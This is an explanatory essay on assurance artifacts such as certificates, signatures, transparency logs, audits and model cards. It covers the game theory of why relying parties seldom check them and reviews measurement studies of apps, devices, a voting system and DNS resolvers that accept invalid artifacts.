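# Assurance evidence that nobody checks, and what it means for AI accountability

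## What assurance artifacts are and what it takes to check one

An assurance artifact is a record that one party produces so that someone else can check a claim. Examples include digital certificates, software signatures, public logs, audit reports, and the model cards in which AI developers describe their systems. An artifact protects the people who depend on it only if somebody checks it, and researchers who have looked for evidence of checking have often found little.

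The most familiar case is a check that web browsers make many times a day. When someone opens their bank's website, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate, a small file that ties the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. The company that signed the file, known as a certification authority, is the *issuer*. It produced the artifact and claims in it that this key belongs to this address. The customer is the *relying party*, who acts on the claim by typing in a password. The *verifier* is whoever carries out the check, in this case the browser, on behalf of a customer who has probably never looked at a certificate. The specification for these certificates, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), gives users' limited "sophistication and attentiveness" as one reason for having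 software automate the validation.

### How a signature works

A signer holds two matched keys, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer's software runs it through a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string called the digest. Changing a single character of the file gives a different digest. The software then computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and the signer sends the file and the signature together. The verifier computes the digest again from the received file and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that digest.

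The arithmetic is easy to follow in RSA, one of the signature methods that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves for US federal agencies. The signer multiplies two secret primes to get a number *n* and derives two exponents, a public *e* and a private *d*. If you raise a number to the power *d* and take the remainder after dividing by *n*, then raise that remainder to the power *e* and take the remainder again, you get the original number back. For example, the primes 3 and 11 give *n* = 33, and the exponents can be *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. Suppose the file's digest is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The verifier computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the file's digest. If someone had altered the file on the way, its digest would be a different number, say 9,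 and would not match. Real schemes also pad the digest, and NIST requires an *n* of at least 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 decimal digits. At that size, nobody has a practical way to recover the two primes and forge a signature.

A match shows that the file is unaltered and that the holder of a particular private key signed it. It doesn't show who that holder is, because anyone can make a working key pair, sign a message with it and, in NIST's example, claim that the President of the United States signed it. NIST's standard therefore distinguishes verifying a signature, which is the arithmetic, from validating it. Validation also requires assurance that the key belongs to the claimed person, that the key is mathematically sound, and that this person had the private key at the time of signing.

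### How a certificate leads back to a root

A certificate ties the key to the name. An authority signs the certificate, so the browser also has to establish whose key made that signature. This checking ends at a short list of authority keys, called trust anchors or roots, that the browser's maker has installed in advance. Because the list is short, an authority on it usually signs a certificate for a second authority, which in turn signs the bank's.

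The browser checks this chain one certificate at a time. Cooper and colleagues set the conditions for a chain of *n* certificates: the trust anchor issued the first, the party named in each certificate issued the next, the last is the one to be validated, and every certificate was valid at the time. The browser uses the key in each certificate to check the signature on the next. It trusts the root's key because the key came by a separate route that the browser already trusted, not because of anything in the chain. The specification treats the choice of which roots to accept as a matter of policy.

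If a thief steals a key before its certificate expires, the authority revokes the certificate rather than waiting for it to expire. It can announce this in a signed list of revoked serial numbers, which the verifier should fetch and consult. If the authority publishes its list weekly, a stolen key may remain usable for up to a week after the authority hears of the theft. Querying an online service removes most of that delay, but the verifier then has to trust the service. With either method, the check depends on recent information that the bank's certificate cannot contain.

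### What an append-only log proves

A certificate can pass every test described so far even if the authority issued it to the wrong person. Transparency logs, which are public, append-only records that anyone can inspect, help expose such certificates. A *monitor* is a party that reads a log for entries that should not be there. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the design for website certificates. An authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp as evidence that the log has accepted it. A bank can then watch the log for certificates in its name that it never requested.

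A structure called a Merkle tree prevents the log's operator from rewriting it undetected. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains, which depends on every entry. To prove that the fourth entry is in a log of seven, the operator supplies three hashes: that of the third entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last three. The verifier hashes the fourth entry, then combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order. If this gives the published root hash, the entry is in the log. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, to about 20 hashes for a million entries.

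A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the root hash when the log had three entries. It can rebuild both the old root and the new one from four hashes in the seven-entry tree. If both are correct, the first three entries are still there, unchanged and in order.

These proofs concern the log's contents and history. The bank knows whether a certificate should exist, but the log's operator usually doesn't, so the log makes wrongful certificates detectable without stopping anyone from issuing them. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs also leave a gap, since a dishonest operator can keep two histories and show different ones to different people. Until outside mechanisms close that gap, they advise treating each log as a trusted third party. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Lasker, 2025) extends the approach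 from certificates, its first use, to signed statements about any kind of supply chain.

### What an auditor or an AI developer asserts

Audit reports involve far more judgement. Suppose a company says it deletes customer records within 30 days, and its customers want more than its word. They might ask for what accountants call an assurance engagement. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), taken from an Australian standard, defines this as an engagement in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion about how something measures up against set criteria. Under that definition, the purpose is to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for it. The accountancy body ICAEW lists the parties as the responsible party (here, the company), the users (its customers) and the practitioner. The practitioner is both the verifier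 of the company's claim and the issuer of a new artifact, the report, on which the customers rely.

The report's claim is narrower than "the company deletes its records". According to the accountancy firm MHA's summary of the international standard, the practitioner describes the scope of the work, any significant inherent limitations, and whether the level of assurance is limited or the higher level, reasonable. A customer can seldom repeat the audit, but can confirm that the report is genuine and check whether its scope covers the system that holds their records.

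A model card is a developer's published description of an AI model, including its intended uses, test results and risks. Developers often call the equivalent document for a whole AI system a system card. Usually no assurance practitioner is involved, so the developer is both the responsible party and the issuer. Checking a reported test score requires rerunning the test, with access to the model, the test questions and the settings. The document is also hard to process with software. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most AI labels of this type are written for human readers and lack standard formats and explicit version numbers.

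Model cards would be easy to sign, but a signature wouldn't show that a card's claims are true. Suppose a developer signs a card that reports a benchmark score of 91% when the model really scored 84%. The signature verifies, the certificate chain leads to a good root, and a log proves that nobody has changed the card since publication. The card has *integrity*, meaning that it is unaltered and comes from the named issuer, but it lacks *truth* because the score is wrong. Conversely, if a mail program changes the line breaks in an accurate card, the signature will no longer verify, though every figure is still right. NIST states explicitly that a failed verification supports no inference about whether the data is correct.

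### Handing the check to someone else

The browser already checks on someone else's behalf. The fullest account of such delegation concerns *remote attestation*, in which hardware signs evidence of what software a distant machine is running. A manufacturer might require this evidence before releasing a valuable machine-learning model to a customer's device, to be sure the device will keep the model secret.

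The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, published *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, as RFC 9334. It divides the work among three roles. The *attester*, here the device, produces evidence such as measurements of its firmware and operating system. The *verifier* compares the evidence with known-good reference values, takes into account what the hardware's maker has vouched for, and issues an attestation result. The *relying party*, here the manufacturer's server, applies its own policy to that result and decides whether to release the model.

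The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and presents that result wherever it needs to. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it. One machine can also act as both verifier and relying party.

Relying parties almost have to delegate the checking. A March 2026 draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise such complex evidence. The variety is difficult even for specialist verifiers. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that each hardware platform has its own evidence format and needs its own checking code. Trustee, an open-source verifier, counts one Intel technology and one AMD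 technology as four platforms, because evidence from Microsoft's Azure cloud is packaged differently from evidence that comes directly from the hardware. *TrustMee* proposes that the attester supply or point to the checking code along with the evidence and that the verifier run it in a sandbox, though someone still has to decide whether to trust that code.

The relying party always has to do part of the checking itself. It must confirm that the result came from its chosen verifier, typically by using a stored key, and it must have chosen a verifier worth trusting. Cloud customers often have little choice of verifier. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the major providers' "confidential computing" services, which are meant to protect customers' data from the provider as well as from outsiders. In most of these services, the customer has to rely on the provider itself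 to perform the attestation.

### Four stages at which assurance can be lost

An artifact protects people only if an issuer produces it, a verifier is able to check it, somebody does check it, and a failed check changes what happens. Assurance can be lost at any of these stages, and the losses compound. The table follows 1,000 occasions when somebody relies on a claim. All the percentages are invented.

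| Stage | Share that gets through (invented) | Occasions left |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer produces an artifact | 80% | 800 |
| A verifier could check it | 60% of those | 480 |
| Somebody checks it | 5% of those | 24 |
| A failure would change what happens | 50% of those | 12 |

Twelve occasions in 1,000 is a *verification rate* of 1.2%. The verification rate is the share of occasions of reliance on which somebody checks the artifact and a failed check would change what happens. The figure means little without its denominator. Among occasions with a checkable artifact, the same twelve make up 2.5%, and counting every check, whether or not a failure would change anything, gives 5%. The invented numbers also suggest where more effort might help. If issuers produced an artifact every time and nothing else changed, the twelve would become fifteen. If verifiers instead checked half of the checkable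 artifacts, rather than one in twenty, the twelve would become 120.

Checking a signed artifact requires both a key to verify the signature and knowledge of what the artifact should contain. A *provenance attestation*, for example, is a signed statement of how a piece of software or a model was produced and from what source. SLSA's *Build*, a verification guide from a framework for software supply chains, tells verifiers to confirm that the signature comes from a build service they trust and that the statement refers to the file they have. It then tells them to compare the statement's contents with expected values, such as the project's official source repository. A verifier who doesn't know which source to expect can confirm the signature and still miss a package built from an attacker's copy of the source.

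On the third stage, the guide says that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". Someone other than the user can do the inspecting. SLSA recommends that package registries, the services from which programmers download software, verify provenance at upload, because rejecting a package there protects every later user. In the table's terms, a single check at the registry can cover a million occasions of reliance, but it gives no protection if an attacker takes over the registry itself.

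The fourth stage depends on what the relying party does when the result is negative or never arrives. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as one way attestation can fail. A relying party that proceeds anyway *fails open*, and one that stops *fails closed*. Failing open keeps services running through an outage, but it also lets an attacker who can block the connection to the verifier bypass the check.

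An artifact that doesn't pass every step of checking isn't necessarily wrong. A signed package is *unverified* if the installer never checked the signature, though the package may be sound. Attestation evidence from a niche platform is *unverifiable* for a verifier that has no code to read it, even if the evidence is accurate. The model card with the inflated score is *false*, whether or not anyone checks it.

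Ordinary use gives few clues about which relying parties check artifacts, because a program that tests every signature behaves the same as one that tests none as long as all the signatures are good. To tell them apart, researchers use an *invalid-artifact test*, in which they present a deliberately bad artifact and see whether the relying party rejects it.

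## Theory: how much checking is enough, and why relying parties do less

A low verification rate can still protect people. If 10,000 people download the same forged file, one person who checks it can catch the forgery and warn the rest. Whether a few checks are enough depends partly on arithmetic and partly on incentives. Economists have studied these incentives using game theory, with models of inspectors and potential cheats.

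### The chance of catching a forgery

Suppose an attacker sends out *k* copies of a bad artifact, and each recipient independently checks with probability *q*. All *k* copies escape detection with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so at least one recipient catches the artifact with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

The software company Docker has reported that users check signatures on its registry at a rate of about 0.05%, or one check in 2,000 downloads. If *q* is 0.05%, an attacker who sends one forgery to one chosen victim has a 0.05% risk of detection. With 1,000 copies the risk is about 39%, and with 10,000 it is about 99%. The same rate of checking will therefore almost always detect a mass attack but almost never a targeted one. Even a mass attack does harm before anyone notices it, because the first check falls, on average, on the 2,000th copy.

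The formula assumes that recipients check independently, that anyone who finds a failure reports it, and that the attacker can't tell who checks. Independence is doubtful because companies tend to set one policy for all their machines. Suppose the 10,000 copies go to ten companies with 1,000 machines each, and one company in 2,000 checks everything while the rest check nothing. The attacker faces ten independent chances of being caught instead of 10,000, and the overall chance of detection drops from 99% to 0.5%. Shared software can have a similar effect, since verifiers running the same flawed program will all miss the same forgery.

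Reporting matters because a user who sees a failed signature may assume the download went wrong and get the file elsewhere. That user is safe, but nobody else is warned. If one failure in ten leads to a report, the effective *q* is 0.005%, and 10,000 copies have only a 39% chance of producing at least one warning.

The formula fails if the attacker can tell who checks. A malicious download server might see which users request signatures and send the forged file only to the others. The chance of detection is then zero, however many forged copies it sends.

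### How issuers and verifiers respond to each other

Verifiers choose the checking rate *q* partly based on how much cheating they expect, and issuers decide whether to cheat partly based on how much checking they expect. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*.

Suppose an issuer who cheats gains *g* if the verifier doesn't check and loses *L* if it does, while an honest issuer gains and loses nothing. If the verifier checks with probability *y*, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − *y*)*g* − *yL*. This is zero when *y* = *g*/(*g* + *L*) and positive when the verifier checks less often than that.

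The verifier's calculation is similar. A check costs *c*, and a missed case of cheating does damage *D*, which is larger than *c*. If the issuer cheats with probability *x*, skipping the check leads to average damage of *xD*, so a check is worth making only when *x* is above *c*/*D*.

Neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. If the issuer never cheated, the verifier would stop checking, and then the issuer would start cheating. The only stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In this equilibrium, the verifier checks at random with probability *g*/(*g* + *L*), and the issuer cheats at random with probability *c*/*D*.

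Under these formulas, a heavier penalty makes the verifier check less often but doesn't change how often the issuer cheats. With *g* = 100, *L* = 900, *c* = 1 and *D* = 50, the verifier checks 10% of the time and the issuer cheats 2% of the time. If the penalty *L* rises to 9,900, the verifier checks only 1% of the time and the issuer still cheats 2% of the time. The heavier penalty would deter the issuer if checking stayed the same, but then the verifier would find nothing and would cut back until cheating was worthwhile again. The share of artifacts that are false and unchecked rises slightly, from 1.80% to 1.98%.

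Halving the cost of a check also halves the cheating rate, to 1%, because the verifier is now willing to check when cheating is rarer. The cheating rate rises when some of the damage falls on other people. If a company that installs a bad software package bears a *D* of only 5 while its customers suffer the other 45, the rate is 20% at the original checking cost.

People in experiments don't behave quite like this. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play an inspection game for money in a Leipzig laboratory. Some could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft brought 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. In equilibrium, the harsher punishment should have cut inspection from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Instead,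 inspection and theft both fell. Under the harsher punishment, people inspected more and stole less than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits in people's strategic reasoning.

Penalties also have some effect in a more recent model. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulated finite groups of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers, so chance can permanently eliminate a strategy. High penalties suppressed crime, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over when penalties were between these levels. But with very few inspectors per citizen, neither the penalty nor the gain mattered. If crime was initially too rare to make inspection worthwhile, the population ended up entirely criminal.

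So the claim that penalties have no effect on cheating looks doubtful. The other half of the prediction is better supported, since the Leipzig inspectors did inspect less when punishments were harsher.

### Committing to check in advance

A verifier can do much better by committing in advance to a rate of checking, as Maschler (1966) analysed in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. With the earlier penalty of 900, suppose the verifier announces that it will check slightly more than 10% of artifacts, chosen at random. If the issuer believes this, honesty is its best choice. Cheating drops from 2% to zero with almost no extra checking, and the verifier's average cost per artifact falls from 1 to about 0.1 because it no longer suffers damage from missed cheating. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*,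 show that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment.

Penalties now become useful as well. With the penalty at 9,900, an announced rate just above 1% keeps the issuer honest.

A verifier's promise to check is hard to keep. Once issuers are honest, checks find nothing, and a verifier that quietly stops checking saves money until somebody notices. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) therefore assumes a "roulette wheel" or similar device whose probabilities others can verify.

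That paper also covers limited inspection budgets. Suppose an inspector can make only three inspections in twelve months, and a cheater who is caught only has to stop. The inspector should then choose the three months at random, with every combination equally likely. The inspected party stays honest as long as any inspections remain. But it can count them, so if all three are used by the end of June, it can cheat safely from July to December.

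### Leaving it to somebody else

When many people rely on the same artifact, each may hope that another will check it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), Diekmann modelled groups in which one volunteer's effort benefits everybody and all lose if nobody volunteers. Diekmann connected this with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968.

Suppose each of *n* relying parties benefits if anybody checks, but a party that checks gives up a tenth of that benefit. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, each checks with a probability *p* that makes checking and waiting equally attractive. A party that waits loses the whole benefit if none of the other *n* − 1 parties checks, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the expected losses from checking and waiting equal gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.1, which determines *p* and the chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ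 that nobody checks.

| Relying parties | Chance that a given party checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 | 10.0% |

In the game, each person becomes much less likely to check as the group grows, but the total number of checks hardly changes. If a million people receive the same file, a checking rate of 0.05% means about 500 checks, roughly 200 times as many as the game predicts.

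The equilibrium is still wasteful. If a check costs 1 and the benefit to each party is 10, then 100 parties together lose 100 on average, including both the cost of checks and the benefits they miss when nobody checks. Appointing one party to check would reduce that total loss to 1.

Real groups may do better than the equilibrium. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) assumes that people have some aversion to unknown odds, and finds that large enough groups always produce a volunteer. In the model, some members always volunteer and others never do, a pattern also seen in experiments. A few enthusiasts who check every release of a program would fit this pattern. Their checks protect everyone who gets the same file they do, but not someone who receives a forgery made specially for that person.

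### When there is nothing to find

Incentives can be weak even for participants whose job includes checking. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, "miners" earn money by adding blocks of transactions and are supposed to check the blocks that others add. Checking takes computing time and earns them nothing. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the *verifier's dilemma* and argued that rational miners have good reason to accept unchecked blocks. In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) modelled the Ethereum network using data from more than 300,000 smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, and found that miners can often earn more by skipping verification.

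Bitcoin had this problem on 4 July 2015, when a small miner produced an invalid block shortly after a rule change took effect. Miners with roughly half the network's computing power had signalled that they would enforce the new rule, but they built on the block without fully checking it. Several large miners lost more than $50,000 in income as a result.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that, under some fairly ordinary conditions, no payment scheme can make it stable for the party doing the work always to be honest and the verifier always to check. The conditions are that the verifier can report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking has a cost. If the work is always honest, a verifier that reports success without checking gives the same answer as one that checks, so it earns the same payment and avoids the cost.

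*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) applies this to AI training, where a verifier might have to rerun part of the training to confirm that a developer did the computation it claims. If the rate of cheating is below a certain threshold, the verifier's best strategy is to report success without checking.

One remedy is to plant harmless errors. If a check costs 1 and finding a planted error earns 50, checking is profitable when more than 2% of artifacts contain one. This threshold is the inspection game's *c*/*D*, with planted errors in place of real cheating. Alharby and colleagues found that inserting invalid blocks helps in their Ethereum model. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) proposes a slightly different remedy, which is to reward people who find errors in others' work and penalise false alarms.

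These schemes need someone who can tell a correct report from an incorrect one. A network with no trusted party may have nobody who can, so Zhao and colleagues design payments that depend on how verifiers' reports compare with one another.

### Choosing which claims to check

Even a verifier that keeps its promises doesn't need to check everything. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts where one side knows an outcome and the other can learn it only by paying to verify it. For example, an investor who funds a firm may be unable to see its returns without a costly audit.

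If audits can't be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm owes a fixed sum, say 110, and the investor doesn't audit if it pays. If the firm says it can't pay, the investor audits to find out what it has, and accepts less. The payment must be the same whenever there is no audit, because otherwise the firm would report whichever unaudited outcome let it pay least. A firm that can pay has no reason to claim that it can't, since the audit would expose it. If the firm earns enough to pay in 95 years out of 100, the investor audits in only 5% of years but still checks every claim that could reduce the payment.

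The low rate is enough because auditors check the claims that a liar would gain from making. By the same reasoning, someone with limited time to check an AI developer's safety report should start with the reassuring results, such as a test showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and spend less time checking the failings that the developer admits.

Townsend also shows that auditing only some of these claims, at random, can be better still. If the penalty for an exposed lie can be harsh enough, the probability of an audit can be as close to zero as one likes, but not zero, because then nothing would discourage lying. These results assume that audits never make mistakes. If they did, very harsh penalties would sometimes fall on honest firms.

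### When little checking is enough

The case for relaxed checking is that artifacts are nearly always sound, so a relying party's time is better spent elsewhere, and that a few other people's checks keep issuers honest. This is most convincing when a well-known issuer sends everybody the same artifact. Suppose an issuer caught cheating loses its whole gain and also pays a penalty. If the chance of detection is *P*, the penalty deters cheating when it is more than (1 − *P*)/*P* times the gain. The numbers below use a *q* of 0.05% and the detection formula's assumptions.

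| Copies of the bad artifact | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.007 |

A software publisher that tampers with a release for 10,000 customers runs a substantial risk of being caught, even if each customer hardly ever checks. The risk is much lower if it tampers with only one customer's copy. Penalties would need to be larger to deter a publisher that could keep what it gained before the first detection.

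Deterrence also requires somebody to punish. An anonymous attacker may face no penalty, and with *L* = 0 the inspection game's formula gives a checking rate of 100%. Against such an attacker, a check mainly protects whoever makes it before relying on the artifact. A browser, for example, checks a site's certificate before the customer types in a password. Even that may not help if the attacker has stolen the issuer's signing key, because the forged signature will verify.

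Low checking can be harmful even when it is rational. The hundred parties in the volunteer's dilemma all act sensibly, but together they lose a hundred times what one appointed checker would cost. A company whose customers bear most of the damage also acts in its own interest when it skips the check.

At a checking rate of 0.05%, an attacker could send 100 separate targeted forgeries and still have a 95% chance that nobody would catch any of them. So if relying parties have hardly ever heard of a forgery, that is little evidence that forgeries are rare.

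## Tests that present invalid certificates, DNS records and routes

Researchers can find out who checks by making their own forgeries. Waiting for real ones works poorly because nobody knows how many there are. In an invalid-artifact test, researchers might present an app with a certificate for the wrong website and see whether the app continues with the connection. If it does, either it never checked the certificate or the check had no effect, and its user is equally exposed in both cases.

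Indirect evidence of checking is less reliable than a direct test. Software can request a signature and then ignore it, or call a checking function and discard the result, and tests have found programs that do both. An operator may also report that checking is switched on when the setting has no effect.

A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance. If an app fails to connect when it receives a bad certificate, it may have detected the problem, or the connection may have dropped for some other reason. Careful testers therefore also present a valid certificate, record or route as a control, and repeat the test several times.

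The results are easy to misquote because testers count different things. An app that accepts a bad certificate on one connection in twenty counts as a failure if the testers count apps, but has a 95% success rate if they count connections.

### Apps, devices and a voting system

A phone app that contacts its maker's server should check the server's certificate, much as a browser would. But programmers can switch the check off, for example to test the app with a temporary server, and may forget to switch it back on.

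Two studies from 2012 showed how common such faults were. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, by Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, presented invalid certificates to software other than browsers. Payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal accepted them, as did Chase bank's Android app. In one Amazon library, the programmer had tried to turn on a check that the name in the certificate matched the server's name, which required setting an option to 2. The programmer entered "true", which the software read as 1, and 1 only required the certificate to contain a name.

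The other study, *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* by Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, used an automated scan to check the code of 13,500 free Android apps and flagged 8% as potentially unsafe. The researchers then picked 100 apps, attacked their connections by hand, and succeeded with 41.

In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test of the same kind. They ran popular Android apps on emulated phones while a program tapped through the screens, and they intercepted each connection an app opened. In one run they presented a certificate signed by an authority the phone didn't trust, and in another a genuine certificate for a different domain. Of the 37,349 apps they managed to test, 8,374 (22%) accepted at least one of these certificates.

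That average combines a failure rate of 3.2% for apps from Google Play with one of 39.4% for apps from AppChina, a store that serves mainland China. Each store supplied about half of the apps in the sample. Google Play has refused apps with some of these faults since 2016, which may explain part of the difference.

Most of the failing apps checked some of their connections. The failure rate per connection was 0.8% for Google Play and 9.9% for AppChina. But when Yang and colleagues used 100 popular failing apps by hand, they found that 39 left at least one login or account connection unprotected. In 27, the exposed connections carried program code, which an attacker might have been able to replace.

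The true failure rates are probably higher. The full scan tapped each app at random, and the program could test only the connections that this tapping caused the app to open. In a trial on apps that the researchers had already attacked by hand, random tapping found only 58% to 74% of the vulnerable ones.

An app's download numbers had almost no relation to whether it failed. Among 100 failing apps with enough old versions to examine, the median app had been vulnerable for 1,384 days, and only 13 had ever been fixed. Code from other companies accounted for 41% of the faults, so one bad library can disable checking in many apps at once.

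In another, harder test, the researchers installed their own root certificate on the phone, and about 75% of apps accepted certificates signed with it. Yang and colleagues keep this result separate because an attacker would first have to get a root onto the victim's phone. The apps that accepted these certificates were trusting the roots that the phone trusts, which is normal practice. The apps that refused used *pinning*, which means they accept only particular certificates or keys.

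Internet-connected cameras, plugs and speakers have no screen on which to show a warning, so users depend on the software to reject invalid certificates. Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, bought 77 popular devices sold in China. When switched back on, 40 of them made connections that used certificates, to a total of 106 servers. When the researchers replaced the certificates on these connections, communication with 38 of the servers (36%) continued as normal, affecting 23 of the 40 devices (58%).

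The researchers could then decrypt the traffic on the unchecked connections. They found device logs, information linking devices to accounts, and a field that they suspect held the device's secret key. An earlier American study by Paracha and colleagues found that 11 of 32 devices accepted replaced certificates. The Chinese figure is higher, but both samples are small, and neither is weighted by how many people own each device.

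The most worrying case is eVACS, the voting system used by about three quarters of voters in the Australian Capital Territory. Its electronic voting booths send votes to a server over the polling place's local network, and its developers added certificates in 2020 to protect the votes on the way. In *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS*, Culnane, Conway and colleagues (2024) examined the code that the electoral authority published in March 2024, which was probably much like the 2020 version. They found that the server's certificate contained no server name, so a booth could not have been checking the name.

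In tests with its default settings, the networking library that eVACS used accepted expired certificates, certificates from untrusted authorities and certificates for the wrong server. The library called OpenSSL, a widely used security program, to validate each certificate, but ignored the errors that OpenSSL correctly returned. Anyone who could intercept traffic on the polling place's network could therefore have posed as the server and read or changed votes.

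Neither the developers' tests nor the audits had caught this fault. Culnane and colleagues argue that the developers should have tested with an invalid certificate. Tests with valid certificates could not have revealed the fault. They also argue that auditors should have found it easily. The library's maker released a fix, and the electoral authority added it to the version it published in September 2024, a month before the next election.

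### Revoked certificates

Browsers do much better than apps at the basic checks, but for years they were poor at detecting revoked certificates. Many queried the authority's online service but accepted the certificate if no answer arrived, and an attacker could usually block the answer. The queries also slowed browsing and revealed to the authority which sites people visited.

Google largely dropped online revocation checks from Chrome in 2012 and instead sent browsers a short list of important revocations. For *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Liu, Tome and colleagues presented revoked certificates to 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Browsers often did not check for revocation, and mobile browsers never did. Chrome's list covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

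Two changes have since made the online query less important. Firefox now uses a system called CRLite to download a compressed record of nearly all revocations and check certificates against it on the user's machine. Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen key, even against a browser that never checks for revocations. Industry rules agreed in 2025 cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its online status service in August 2025.

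### Signed answers from the domain name system

Before a browser can connect to a bank's website, it needs the numerical address of the bank's server. It gets this from the domain name system (DNS), usually through a *resolver*, a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver finds the address, passes it on and keeps a copy for later customers. In the original system, resolvers had no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. An attacker who got a false address for the bank into a resolver's stored copies could send any customer who looked up the bank to the wrong server.

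DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, adds signatures to DNS records. The owner of example.com signs the domain's records and publishes the public key. The operator of .com then publishes a signed fingerprint of that key, and the operator of the DNS root does the same for .com's key. A resolver that knows the root's key can verify each key below it in turn, much as a browser checks a chain of certificates. If a signature is wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of the answer.

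If .com has no fingerprint for example.com, the standard tells resolvers to treat the domain as unsigned and accept its records without checking them. A domain owner who signs everything but forgets to have the fingerprint published gets no protection. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues) found that about 30% of signed .com, .net and .org domains had this problem in 2016, and that only about 1% of domains had signing keys at all.

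A resolver asks for signatures by setting a flag in its query. Some earlier studies counted these requests in server logs, but a request doesn't prove that the resolver checks the signatures it receives. In early 2017, Chung and colleagues tested whether resolvers do, using a paid service that routes web traffic through the computers of people who have agreed to this in exchange for free software. The service gave them access to 403,355 computers in 177 countries, which used 59,513 resolvers.

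Each computer first fetched a page from a correctly signed domain that the researchers controlled. It then tried versions of the domain with deliberate faults, such as an expired or incorrect signature. If the page still loaded, the resolver hadn't enforced the check, but if it didn't, the resolver might have rejected the signature or the connection might have failed. The researchers therefore counted only resolvers they had tested at least ten times, and classified a resolver as validating if more than 90% of its users got an error.

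83% of all resolvers requested signatures (the paper's abstract gives 82%). The researchers could thoroughly test 4,427 of these, and only 543 (12%) validated the signatures. The often-quoted 12% is therefore a share of the resolvers that request signatures. If the tested resolvers were typical, about 10% of all resolvers validated signatures, and most of the rest requested them but didn't check them.

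The validating resolvers rejected every faulty version, so the problem was rarely a check that only partly worked. The pattern was similar among 15 public resolver services that the researchers tested separately. Five, including Google's, validated the signatures. Another five requested signatures at least some of the time but accepted bad ones, and the other five didn't request them.

Nosyk, Korczyński and Duda (2024), in *Guardians of DNS Integrity*, tested resolvers without having to run the tests from other people's computers. They sent queries to 2.8 billion addresses and found 4.6 million open resolvers, which answer questions from anybody. Most of these only forwarded the question to another machine, so the researchers could not tell where any checking took place. They kept about 49,000 that resolved queries themselves and asked each to look up one correctly signed domain and seven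 misconfigured ones.

Six of the seven faults should have led to an error. The seventh was a missing fingerprint, which a correct resolver has to accept. The researchers removed 389 resolvers from the count because they had seemed to validate but also rejected the domain with the missing fingerprint.

Of the open resolvers, 78.8% signalled support for DNSSEC. Under 18% of those validated, and 64% accepted every faulty domain. Most of the rest gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, and excluding them would raise the share that validated to about 22%.

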